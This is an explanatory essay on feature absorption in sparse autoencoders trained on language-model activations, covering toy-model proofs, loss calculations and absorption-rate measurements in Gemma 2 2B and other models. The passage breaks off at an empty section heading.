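# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders: distortion or perspective?

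## Sparse autoencoders and the features they are meant to find

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a handful of active units drawn from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept a person can recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined one such unit in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The unit fires on most words that begin with S, so anyone who inspected it would label it "starts with S". It does not fire on "short", although the language model can spell that word. A more specific unit, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fires instead. The researchers named this pattern feature absorption.

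The unit's inactivity on "short" can be interpreted as part of a partial but true description of the network, in which a more specific unit covers "short", or as an error, since "short" does start with S and the network has that information. The choice matters in practice because anyone who relied on such a unit to detect bias or deception would miss cases without warning. It also matters for perspectival realism, the view that science gains knowledge of a mind-independent world, but always from a particular perspective. Perspectival realists need some way to tell a partial view from a mistake.

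### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers holds a list of numbers for every token. This list, called the activation, can also be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the layer under study, so each activation there was a vector of 512 numbers. A single neuron often doesn't stand for any one thing. For example, one neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

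A more promising hypothesis is that features correspond to directions in the activation space, which need not line up with any single neuron. A feature here is a property that the network represents in its activations. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation as $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2$ when two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $w_1$ and $w_2$. The features can be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

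Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a simple test of this additivity in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They passed pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together through a vision network. The sum of the vectors for the separate pictures was close to the vector for the combined one. The same held for photographs of a real dog and a real cat. Over ten further examples, the effect was clear in the network's vectors and absent from the raw pixels.

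A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably has to represent many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks use nearly perpendicular directions, which are far more numerous in high-dimensional spaces. They call this representation of more features than dimensions superposition. It causes interference, because an active feature makes others look slightly active too.

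Five features can share two dimensions if their directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and a reading along either of the other two gives about −0.81. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.81, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31. But if both neighbours of a silent feature are active at once, their overlaps add up to 0.62, which is harder to tell from a real signal. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse (rarely active). In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, a tiny network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when it was trained on features that were always active, but stored extra ones in overlapping directions when the features were sparse.

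They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They also found "feature" hard to define, and considered three working definitions without committing to any. The same difficulty arises whenever someone says that a dictionary has got a feature right or wrong.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If an activation is a sum of feature directions, we would like to work out from it which features are active and how strongly. When the activation has 512 numbers and there are thousands of unknown strengths, infinitely many answers fit. Assuming that only a few features are active at a time narrows them down, and methods that use this assumption are called dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak method of this kind, the sparse autoencoder. They worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot extract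 from its own activations. A sparse autoencoder is built much like the network's layers, so it should have similar abilities.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a list of offsets, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets low scores to zero. The output $f(x)$ has one entry per unit. There are usually many more entries than in $x$, and nearly all of them are zero. The decoder then adds up fixed directions $d_i$, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each in proportion to $f_i(x)$. The total, $\hat{x}$, should come out close to $x$. Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of offsets to lower a loss:

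$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many units, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The common variants differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU for $\sigma$ and the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths $f_i(x)$, for $S$. L1 is easy to train with because it changes smoothly, but it penalizes how strong the active units are as well as how many are active. Suppose a unit whose direction has length 1 should have strength 1. Its part of the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so the unit ends up too weak.

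Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the number of active units directly. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each unit its own threshold, sets scores below it to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. Its penalty is based on the number of active units. In the example above, the loss becomes $(1-f)^2 + \lambda$ for any active unit, so the best strength is exactly 1 as long as $\lambda$ is below 1. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the loss is lower with the unit off. Because the count changes in jumps, it gives no gradient for adjusting the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient of the average loss instead.

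All of these variants favour accurate reconstruction from few active units. The loss has no term for human concepts or for what the network later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues left these later effects out of training and used them afterwards to check the units they had found. Absorption can arise under such a loss because the loss is lower when one active unit covers "short" than when two do.

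### Latents are not features

Much of the literature, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, calls the autoencoder's units "features", which makes the question about "short" hard to state. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes latents from features. A latent is one learned unit of the autoencoder, made up of the function $f_i$ that determines when it fires and the direction $d_i$ that it adds to the reconstruction. A feature belongs to the network, and a latent may or may not capture it. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the decoder's columns "candidate feature directions" and denies that a sparse autoencoder reveals a unique set of features.

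Suvorikova and colleagues prove that latents in two dictionaries can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion but have orthogonal directions. Both can happen even when the dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. So "this is the latent for words starting with S" may be a claim about the latent's direction or about when it fires, and the two claims need different evidence. The problem with "short" concerns when the latent fires.

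A dictionary is the full set of latents in one sparse autoencoder. Its width is the number of latents, and its L0 is the average number that fire on a token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The narrowest had 768 latents and an L0 of about 35, and the widest had 98,304 latents and an L0 of about 44. The widest dictionary therefore had 128 times as many latents, but only about nine more fired on an average token, and its reconstruction error was less than half that of the narrowest.

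### Checking a latent against a concept

"Starts with S" and "short" form a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues call one feature the parent and another its child if the parent is present whenever the child is. Here "starts with S" is the parent, because the word "short" always starts with S, and so do many other words.

To show that a latent misses its feature, researchers need an independent way to detect the feature. They use a probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from the activations. Chanin and colleagues gave the model lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on the activation at the word to be spelled. If the probe for S succeeds on "short", the activation contains the information in a form that a linear classifier can read, though the network may not use it.

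Ablation tests whether the network uses a latent. The experimenter sets the latent to zero, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the original. In the spelling task, Chanin and colleagues measured the margin between the network's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other 25. If zeroing a latent at the word "dog" shrinks the margin for D, that latent was contributing to the answer.

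Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of correct cases on which it fires. Suppose 100 words in a sample start with S, and a latent fires on 80 words, of which 76 start with S. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 76%. A gap like the one at "short" lowers recall but not precision. It is easy to overlook because people usually label a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and these never include a word on which it doesn't fire. In the many dictionaries Chanin and colleagues examined, a low L0 tended to go with high precision and low recall, and a high L0 with the reverse.

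We can also use the same two measures to judge the label. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers all of those firings, so its recall is good, but it also predicts firings on every other "stop", where the latent does not fire. The problem there is that the label is too broad, not that the latent is defective. The label "starts with S" similarly predicts that its latent will fire on "short", and it does not. We cannot tell from the two measures alone whether the fault is in the latent or in the label.

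### Feature splitting and the level of detail

Bricken and colleagues found a milder version of this puzzle when they trained dictionaries of several widths on the same layer and looked at latents for base64, a scheme that writes binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. This is an example of feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one general latent in a narrower one.

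The three latents at first looked like a bug, because one that the researchers had taken to mean "base64" failed to fire on some base64 strings. One latent responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers first suspected this third pattern from a token that decodes to six spaces. Together, the three covered roughly the same strings as the old single latent. These distinctions also matched patterns in the network's predictions. After a lone digit, the next token is unlikely to be another digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two, and the digit latent accordingly gave little support to another digit.

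Latents for the word "the" in mathematical prose also became more specific in a wider dictionary. A latent in the narrower dictionary raised the probability of generic continuations like "denominator" and "theorem". In the wider one, a latent for machine learning raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and a latent for abstract algebra and topology did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

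Bricken and colleagues conjectured from cases like these that there is an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters, which a dictionary of unlimited width would list individually. A narrower dictionary would cover roughly the same features less specifically, giving a "summary" of them, so the choice of width would matter less than it seems. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) instead compares increasing the width to using a stronger microscope, and cites a single San Francisco latent at a width of 1 million that becomes two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million.

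Bricken and colleagues already saw latents merge as well as split from one width to the next, so the refinements do not form a simple tree. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also raises the possibility that a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, which may be the category the network uses.

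Still, the idea of a level of detail fits the base64 case well. The apparent gap closed once someone found a better label, "letters in base64", which a person might have thought of beforehand. The equivalent label for the Gemma latent would be "starts with S, except for 'short'". In Gemma, the general and specific latents are also in the same dictionary, which makes it harder to attribute the exception to a choice of width.

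## How a sparsity penalty produces absorption

The true features of a real language model are unknown, which makes it hard to say why a latent misses one. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from features they chose. Absorption appeared once one of these features occurred only together with another.

### Four features and four latents

The artificial activations had 50 dimensions and contained up to four features. Each feature had a direction of length 1, at right angles to the other three, so there was no superposition. A feature was either absent or present at strength 1, and an activation was the sum of the directions of the features present. One feature occurred in 25% of activations and the other three in 5% each. The autoencoder had four latents, enough for one per feature. Chanin and colleagues trained it on 100 million activations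 with a very weak L1 penalty ($\lambda = 0.00003$).

In the first experiment, the features occurred independently, and the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. Each latent fired exactly when its feature was present, and its decoder direction matched the feature's.

For the second experiment, Chanin and colleagues made one of the rare features a child of the common one, so that it occurred only in activations that also contained the common feature, its parent. The child still occurred in 5% of activations, while 20% contained the parent without the child and 75% contained neither. The latents for the other two features came out as before. The parent latent still had the parent's direction in its decoder, but it no longer fired when the child was present. The child latent fired exactly when the child was present, but its decoder direction was now a mixture of the parent's direction and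 the child's. This is the same pattern as at "short", but here the true features are known.

Independence prevents absorption here because the child often occurs without the parent, as it did in 3.75% of activations (0.05 × 0.75) in the first experiment. If the child's latent had included the parent's direction, it would have wrongly added the parent to each of those reconstructions, and the other latents could not have removed it because they can only add their own directions. In the second experiment, the parent was always present when the child was, so adding it was never a mistake.

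### The encoder and the decoder come apart

Let $u$ be the parent's direction and $v$ the child's. When absorption is complete, the two latents have the following form, if we ignore the lengths of the vectors for the moment:

| | Encoder | Decoder | On the parent alone | On parent and child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $u - v$ | $u$ | fires | silent |
| Absorbing latent | $v$ | $u + v$ | silent | fires |

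The encoder computes a latent's score as a dot product. Because $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are at right angles, $u \cdot u$ and $v \cdot v$ are 1 and $u \cdot v$ is 0. The parent latent therefore scores $(u - v) \cdot u = 1$ on the parent alone and $(u - v) \cdot (u + v) = 1 - 1 = 0$ on the parent and child together. The $-v$ term in its encoder cancels the parent's contribution when the child is present. The absorbing latent scores 0 on the parent alone and 1 on the pair, and its decoder then supplies both directions.

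So the parent latent has the right direction but the wrong firing pattern. The absorbing latent fires correctly for the child, but its direction is wrong. Suvorikova and colleagues separate direction from firing pattern when they ask whether two latents are the same. Comparing only the parent latent's decoder direction with the true feature would show a perfect match and miss the gap in its firing. *Tree SAE* (2026) derives a similar asymmetry for the point at which training has converged. There too, the parent's encoder contains a negative amount of the child's direction, and the child's encoder is nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction.

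This arrangement would be impossible if the encoder and decoder had to share weights, since $u - v$ and $u$ are different vectors. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry between encoder and decoder might help researchers detect absorption, or even recover the hierarchy among features, though they add that the two may differ for other reasons.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

The experiment shows that training arrives at absorption, and Chanin and colleagues also give a proof that explains why. They describe a series of dictionaries with a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption). Writing $e_1$ and $d_1$ for the encoder and decoder vectors of the parent latent, and $e_2$ and $d_2$ for those of the child's latent, the series is

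$$e_1 = u - \delta v, \qquad d_1 = u, \qquad e_2 = v, \qquad d_2 = v + \delta u.$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent has only its own feature. At $\delta = 1$, we get the table above. The encoder uses a ReLU, and there are no offsets.

The first step is to check the reconstruction. If neither feature is present, both latents stay at zero and so does the output. If only the parent is present, the parent latent fires at strength 1, the other latent doesn't fire, and the output is $u$. If both are present, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child's latent at 1, so the output is

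$$(1 - \delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v.$$

The child's latent supplies whatever the parent latent no longer contributes. Since the child never occurs without the parent, the reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$.

The second step is to add up the strengths, since these are what the L1 penalty measures. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is. The strengths sum to $2 - \delta$ in the first case and to 1 in the second, so the average cost is

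$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

The sparsity penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, provided the child feature sometimes occurs. In the toy model, $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, so the penalty falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The reconstruction error is zero throughout the series, so full absorption has the lowest total loss for any positive $\lambda$. For the same reason, a low reconstruction error is not evidence against absorption.

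### The length of the decoder vector

The proof leaves a step open because it does not fix the length of the decoder vectors. At full absorption, $d_2 = u + v$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the child's latent can fire at strength 1 and contribute a vector longer than 1. Any latent could halve its L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the length of its decoder vector and halving its strength. Bricken and colleagues ruled this out by holding every decoder vector to length 1, and Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, adopts the same constraint for the same reason.

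With unit-length vectors, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ to make the same contribution, and the cost becomes

$$p_{11}\left[(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right] + p_{10}.$$

At full absorption this is $0.20 + 0.05\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.271. This figure is a new calculation from the toy model's frequencies; Chanin and colleagues do not report it. Absorption still reduces the penalty, but by about 0.029 rather than 0.05, so a bit over 40% of the reduction in the original proof came from the longer vector. The penalty still falls throughout the range from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$.

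*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version with unit-length directions. If the parent has strength $z_1$ and the child $z_2$, moving a share $\alpha$ of the parent to the child's latent changes the strengths to $(1 - \alpha)z_1$ and $\sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$. The second is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are $\alpha z_1$ and $z_2$, so it is shorter than those two sides together, and the sum of the strengths always falls. With both strengths at 1, this is the calculation above.

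Jin and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual penalties scoring each input separately. The parent latent can represent the parent feature on one input, while the child's latent represents it on the next. The loss doesn't penalize this inconsistency because no term in it compares the two inputs.

Chanin and colleagues state that their argument assumes the autoencoder learns weights from one particular family, so it doesn't prove that no other dictionary would do better. For exact reconstruction of these two features, however, we can rule out a dictionary with a lower penalty if all decoder vectors have length 1 and the decoder has no offset. The strengths on an input must then add up to at least the length of the activation, since a path between two points can't be shorter than the straight line. The activation has length 1 when only the parent is present and $\sqrt{2}$ when both features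 are, so the average penalty can't go below 0.271, which full absorption already achieves. Dorrell shows, without assuming a particular family of weights, that separate latents for a parent and its child are not even locally optimal under an L1 penalty.

### Partial absorption

The argument so far assumed that features are either absent or present at strength 1. The proof by Jin and colleagues allows other strengths, but it assumes that the reconstruction stays equally good, which is exactly true only if the parent and child keep a fixed ratio. Because a latent has a single decoder direction, an absorbing latent that supplies equal amounts of parent and child will do so even on an input where the parent is weaker.

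Chanin and colleagues tested this by letting the parent's strength vary around 1 while the child's stayed fixed. In another experiment, they kept the strengths at 1 but left out the parent in 5% of the child's occurrences. The table shows sample inputs from both experiments, with the strengths of the true features on the left and the latents' strengths on the right.

| Experiment | Parent | Child | Parent latent | Child's latent |
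|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes occurs alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first experiment, when the parent and child features are both at full strength, the parent latent still fires, but at 0.22 instead of 1. Its activation drops to 0.12 when the parent feature weakens to 0.90, and to zero at 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They explain that the absorbing latent contributes a fixed proportion of the parent feature, and the parent latent fires weakly to add whatever is missing.

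We can work out that proportion from the table if we assume that decoder directions have length 1. When the absorbing latent has a strength of 1.27 and supplies 1.00 of the child, it also supplies about 0.78 of the parent, because $1.00^2 + 0.78^2$ is close to $1.27^2$. Adding 0.22 from the parent latent gives 1.00, and adding 0.12 gives 0.90, which match the parent's strength in those two cases. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the absorbing latent already supplies slightly too much of it, so the parent latent adds nothing.

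The absorbing latent settles at 0.78, below the average of 1, because the parent latent can make up a shortfall but can't remove an excess. The fixed share therefore has to sit towards the low end of the parent's range. The strengths for a full-strength pair then add up to 1.49, which is more than the 1.41 of full absorption but well below the 2 that separate latents would need.

The second experiment produced milder absorption. When both features are present, the parent latent fires at 0.67, and by the same arithmetic the child latent supplies roughly the remaining third. This time absorption harms the reconstruction, because on the rare inputs where the child occurs alone, its latent still fires at 0.95 and adds about 0.3 of a parent that isn't there. The lower penalty on many inputs outweighs the small error on these few. A strong statistical association is therefore enough to produce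 some absorption, even without a strict rule such as "every instance of 'short' starts with S".

Partial absorption also means that whether the parent latent "fails to fire" depends on the researcher's cut-off. A strength of 0.22 counts as firing if the cut-off is zero, but not if it is 0.5.

### Counting active latents

An L1 penalty increases with how strongly latents fire, so absorption might be specific to L1. Chanin and colleagues tested this with a batch TopK autoencoder, which has no L1 term. This variant of TopK keeps the highest activations across a whole batch of inputs. With $k = 2$, an average of two latents fire per input, though a single input may use more or fewer.

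Four features were too few for this method, so they used 12, again at right angles to one another. Ten of them occurred independently, each with probability 0.15. The other two were a parent, which occurred with probability 0.4, and a child, which occurred in 60% of the activations that contained the parent. Absorption between parent and child was again very clear.

The frequencies explain why. The ten independent features contribute 1.5 active features per input on average, the parent 0.4 and the child 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), which makes 2.14. One latent per feature would therefore need slightly more than the budget of two, and would have to leave out 0.14 features per input. Under full absorption, a single latent covers parent and child on the 24% of inputs that contain both. The average drops to 1.90, which fits the budget with some room to spare. In the L1 experiment absorption lowered the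 penalty and left the error alone, whereas here it lowers the error because the number of active latents can't change. (One figure caption gives $k$ as 12, but with 12 features that would leave no pressure to economise at all.)

Jin and colleagues include TopK in their proof for the same reason, since full absorption uses one latent for a pair that needs two under separate coding. They pass quickly over one difference, which is that partial absorption lowers the L1 penalty but not the number of active latents. A parent latent that fires at 0.22 uses as much of the TopK budget as one that fires at 1.

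The penalty that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use with JumpReLU also counts active latents, so it should make partial absorption less common. Leaving out the correction of 0.22 in the table adds about 0.05 ($0.22^2$) to the squared error, so under such a penalty the correction lowers the loss only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.05. Above that, the loss is lower if the parent latent is inactive. This assumes that the decoder directions are the same as under L1, which might not be true.

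Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, also studies a penalty on the number of active latents, but uses "absorption" for something else. There it means that several children, such as apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction for the family. With $k$ active children, each differing from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, the shared direction alone becomes cheaper than separate child latents once

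$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

Replacing $k$ active child latents with one shared latent reduces the sparsity penalty by $\lambda(k - 1)$, but it loses the differences between the children, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. With two active children, the replacement lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds $2\alpha^2$. So Zhang's kind of absorption discards information and happens only above a certain penalty. The kind in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues discards nothing when the hierarchy is strict and strengths are fixed, and has no threshold.

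### Could absorption be a failure of training?

Another possible explanation is that training gets stuck at solutions that contain absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of this kind for sparse autoencoders and several related methods. Its central concept is the partial minimum, a set of weights where changing only the decoder cannot lower the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder while keeping the same latents firing on the same features.

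The simplest example from Tang and colleagues has two features and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and outputs the average of their directions, and the second never fires. The error is 1, although a solution with zero error exists. Yet the decoder is the best one for that encoder, and the encoder can't be improved while the second latent stays off. Tang and colleagues prove that there is a suboptimal solution of this kind for every way of dividing the features among the latents that gives some latent two or more features, as long as an encoder can produce that division.

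Tang and colleagues then apply this to hierarchies. Suppose one "dog" latent responds to four breeds. If an encoder can produce that pattern, an encoder can also produce one in which the border collie has its own latent and the "dog" latent responds only to the other three breeds. To prove this, they lower the "dog" latent's scores until the lowest-scoring breed falls below the threshold, then add a latent for that breed. They conclude that absorption arises naturally from hierarchies and persists as a partial minimum.

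The theory covers more methods, but it doesn't generalise the argument about the sparsity penalty. It analyses a loss with no sparsity penalty, and it approximates the full loss by considering activations with one feature at a time. That approximation is justified by assuming that features occur independently, but a parent and child are dependent by definition. Since no two features are present together, one latent can never cover both and remove the need for another to fire. In the example, "dog" is only a name for the group of breeds, not a feature with its own direction. The theorem shows that a gap is possible and that training could get stuck near one, but not that training tends to produce one.

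The two accounts also make different predictions about better training. If absorption were mainly a trap, a better training procedure should reduce it. But in the toy model with a strict hierarchy, the dictionary with separate latents has the higher loss, so better training should increase absorption. The toy experiments favour this second account, at least for features that occur together as reliably as "short" and "starts with S".

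One result from Tang and colleagues does fit the argument about the sparsity penalty. They prove that when there are more latents than features, many solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, and some of these recover none of the true features. The series indexed by $\delta$ is a small example with two latents. Its members all reconstruct the data equally well, so the sparsity penalty determines which one is selected.

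### An accurate reconstruction and a wrong classification

In the second toy experiment, the parent feature is present in 25% of activations, but the parent latent fires in only 20%. It never fires without the parent, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. The dictionary as a whole still contains the missing information, because the parent is present exactly when either the parent latent or the absorbing latent fires. Someone who knew about the absorption could use both latents to classify every activation correctly.

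We can call these missed cases errors because Chanin and colleagues put the parent into those activations themselves. The activations alone would not show this. Apart from the two unrelated features, the autoencoder's input in the second experiment is always zero, $u$, or $u + v$. These inputs fit a parent with a child, but they fit equally well with two features that never occur together, one with direction $u$ and the other with direction $u + v$, and under that description neither latent misses any cases.

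The experiment with varying strengths is harder to redescribe in this way. In it, the amount of $u$ varies between activations whether or not the child is present, while the amount of $v$ is always 1 when the child is present. A single parent feature accounts for all of the variation in $u$, but two exclusive features do not, because the second would contain $u$ and $v$ in a fixed ratio. The autoencoder still moved most of the parent into the child's latent, and when the parent was weakest, the parent latent did not fire at all.

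## Absorption measured in language models

No one has a list of the features in a real language model's activations, as Chanin and colleagues had in their toy experiments, but spelling is a good substitute. Every word has a known first letter, while labels for sarcasm or bias might be a matter of opinion. The network's input doesn't show the spelling, because each token arrives as a single vocabulary item and not as a string of letters. A network that names the first letter correctly must therefore have learned it as a fact about the token.

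### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues restricted the test to tokens made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with some solved examples before each word. The model was good at naming the first letter for tokens of all lengths, although its accuracy at spelling whole words fell as the words got longer. The researchers trained their 26 probes on 80% of the tokens and ran all comparisons on the other 20%. They took their sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public Google DeepMind collection that covers every layer of the model. The ones they used had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a range of L0 values.

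For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) with the probe's direction. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a few. Picking the latent with a probe limited to one latent gave nearly identical results, so the selection method is unlikely to explain much of what follows.

They scored each latent with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only when both are high. No dictionary's letter latents matched the probes. This alone is weak evidence against the dictionaries, since the probes were trained on labels and the dictionaries were not. The tradeoff between precision and recall is more informative.

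Absorption would explain the low recall at low L0, because it lets the SAE use one fewer active latent, but not the low precision at high L0. On average, F1 was best in between, at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in the later layers, but the best L0 varied by letter. The latents for rare letters like Z did best at the lowest L0, while those for some other letters did best at around 30 to 50.

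### The latent that misses "short"

The "starts with S" latent is latent 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 59. Its F1 is 0.81, which would result from, for example, 95% precision and 71% recall. On a sample prompt with a series of S-words, it fired on every one except "short", which the probe classified correctly. Latent 1085, a latent for "short", fired there instead.

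The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction at "short" as latent 6510 adds elsewhere. Ablation experiments confirmed that the network's answer for "short" depends on this component.

In the toy model, a fully absorbing latent contained parent and child in equal amounts, so its cosine similarity with the parent was 0.71. Latent 1085 has a similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction, which means the rest of its direction is about eight times as large as the S component. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the rest carries other concepts connected with the word "short". The S component is therefore easy to overlook, because someone who inspected the latent would see a latent for one word and have little reason to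 suspect that it also represents the word's first letter.

### The absorption rate

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues first had to decide which latents should count as parent latents. A dictionary may have one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l, and a word that either of them covers has not been missed. They therefore trained probes that could use only the best $k$ latents and increased $k$ one step at a time. If the extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as a further parent latent. A token then counts as absorbed if it meets four conditions:

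- The probe classifies its first letter correctly.
- None of the parent latents fires.
- The latent whose ablation most reduces the margin for the correct letter has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
- The effect of ablating that latent is larger than the effect for any other latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. The researchers estimated the ablation effects with integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids a separate run of the network for every latent. If a letter had more than 200 missed tokens, they tested a random 200 and estimated the total from those.

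Suppose the probe correctly classifies 480 tokens that start with S, and the parent latents fire on 420 of them. Of the 60 missed tokens, 24 have one absorbing latent that meets the last two conditions. The absorption rate is then 24/480, or 5%, although the parent latents miss 12.5% of the tokens. The other 36 missed tokens might involve several absorbing latents at once, or the dictionary might not have captured their first letter.

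Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases. They report that values from 0.01 to 0.05 also work for the gain in F1, from just above 0 to just below 0.05 for the cosine similarity, and from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect. The cosine condition is weak, since a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would pass it roughly one time in nine. They used it mainly to avoid running ablations on latents that were obviously unrelated to the letter, and most of the absorbing latents they found had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15. The evidence for absorption therefore comes mostly from the ablation effect. At "short", that effect was above 6 for latent 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other latent.

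The absorption rate relies on ablation, so it covers only layers 0 to 17 of Gemma's 26. Around layer 18, the network copies information about the word's first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has little effect on the answer, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything.

The researchers think the measured rate is probably too low, even in the earlier layers. It leaves out tokens where several latents share the absorbed feature, and it misses partial absorption because a parent latent that fires weakly still counts as firing. The researchers accepted the undercount because they wanted clear proof that absorption occurs in real dictionaries.

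### Width, L0 and other networks

The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It showed no obvious pattern across layers but varied a lot between letters. The effect of L0 fits the toy experiments, where pressure towards fewer active latents produced absorption. Width probably matters because a latent for "short" can only absorb "starts with S" if the dictionary has such a latent, and wider dictionaries have more latents for single words.

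*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same two trends for ReLU and TopK dictionaries at three widths. It also reports an exception in which absorption did not cause the low recall. In the ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the latents closest to a letter's probe fired on only 9% to 70% of the words with that letter. No other latent absorbed the words they missed, because these dictionaries had no latent for the letter. To avoid mistaking a missing latent for absorption, *Tree SAE* counts a latent as a letter latent only if its F1 is above 0.4.

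The Gemma Scope dictionaries all use JumpReLU and were trained on one network, so Chanin and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They used an L1 penalty for both networks and added TopK dictionaries for Llama. The L1 dictionaries had L0 values between 25 and 50 for Qwen2 and between 27 and 110 for Llama. Absorption occurred with both methods and in both networks. The sample was small, but the results make it unlikely that absorption is limited to Gemma or to JumpReLU.

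### A score without ablation

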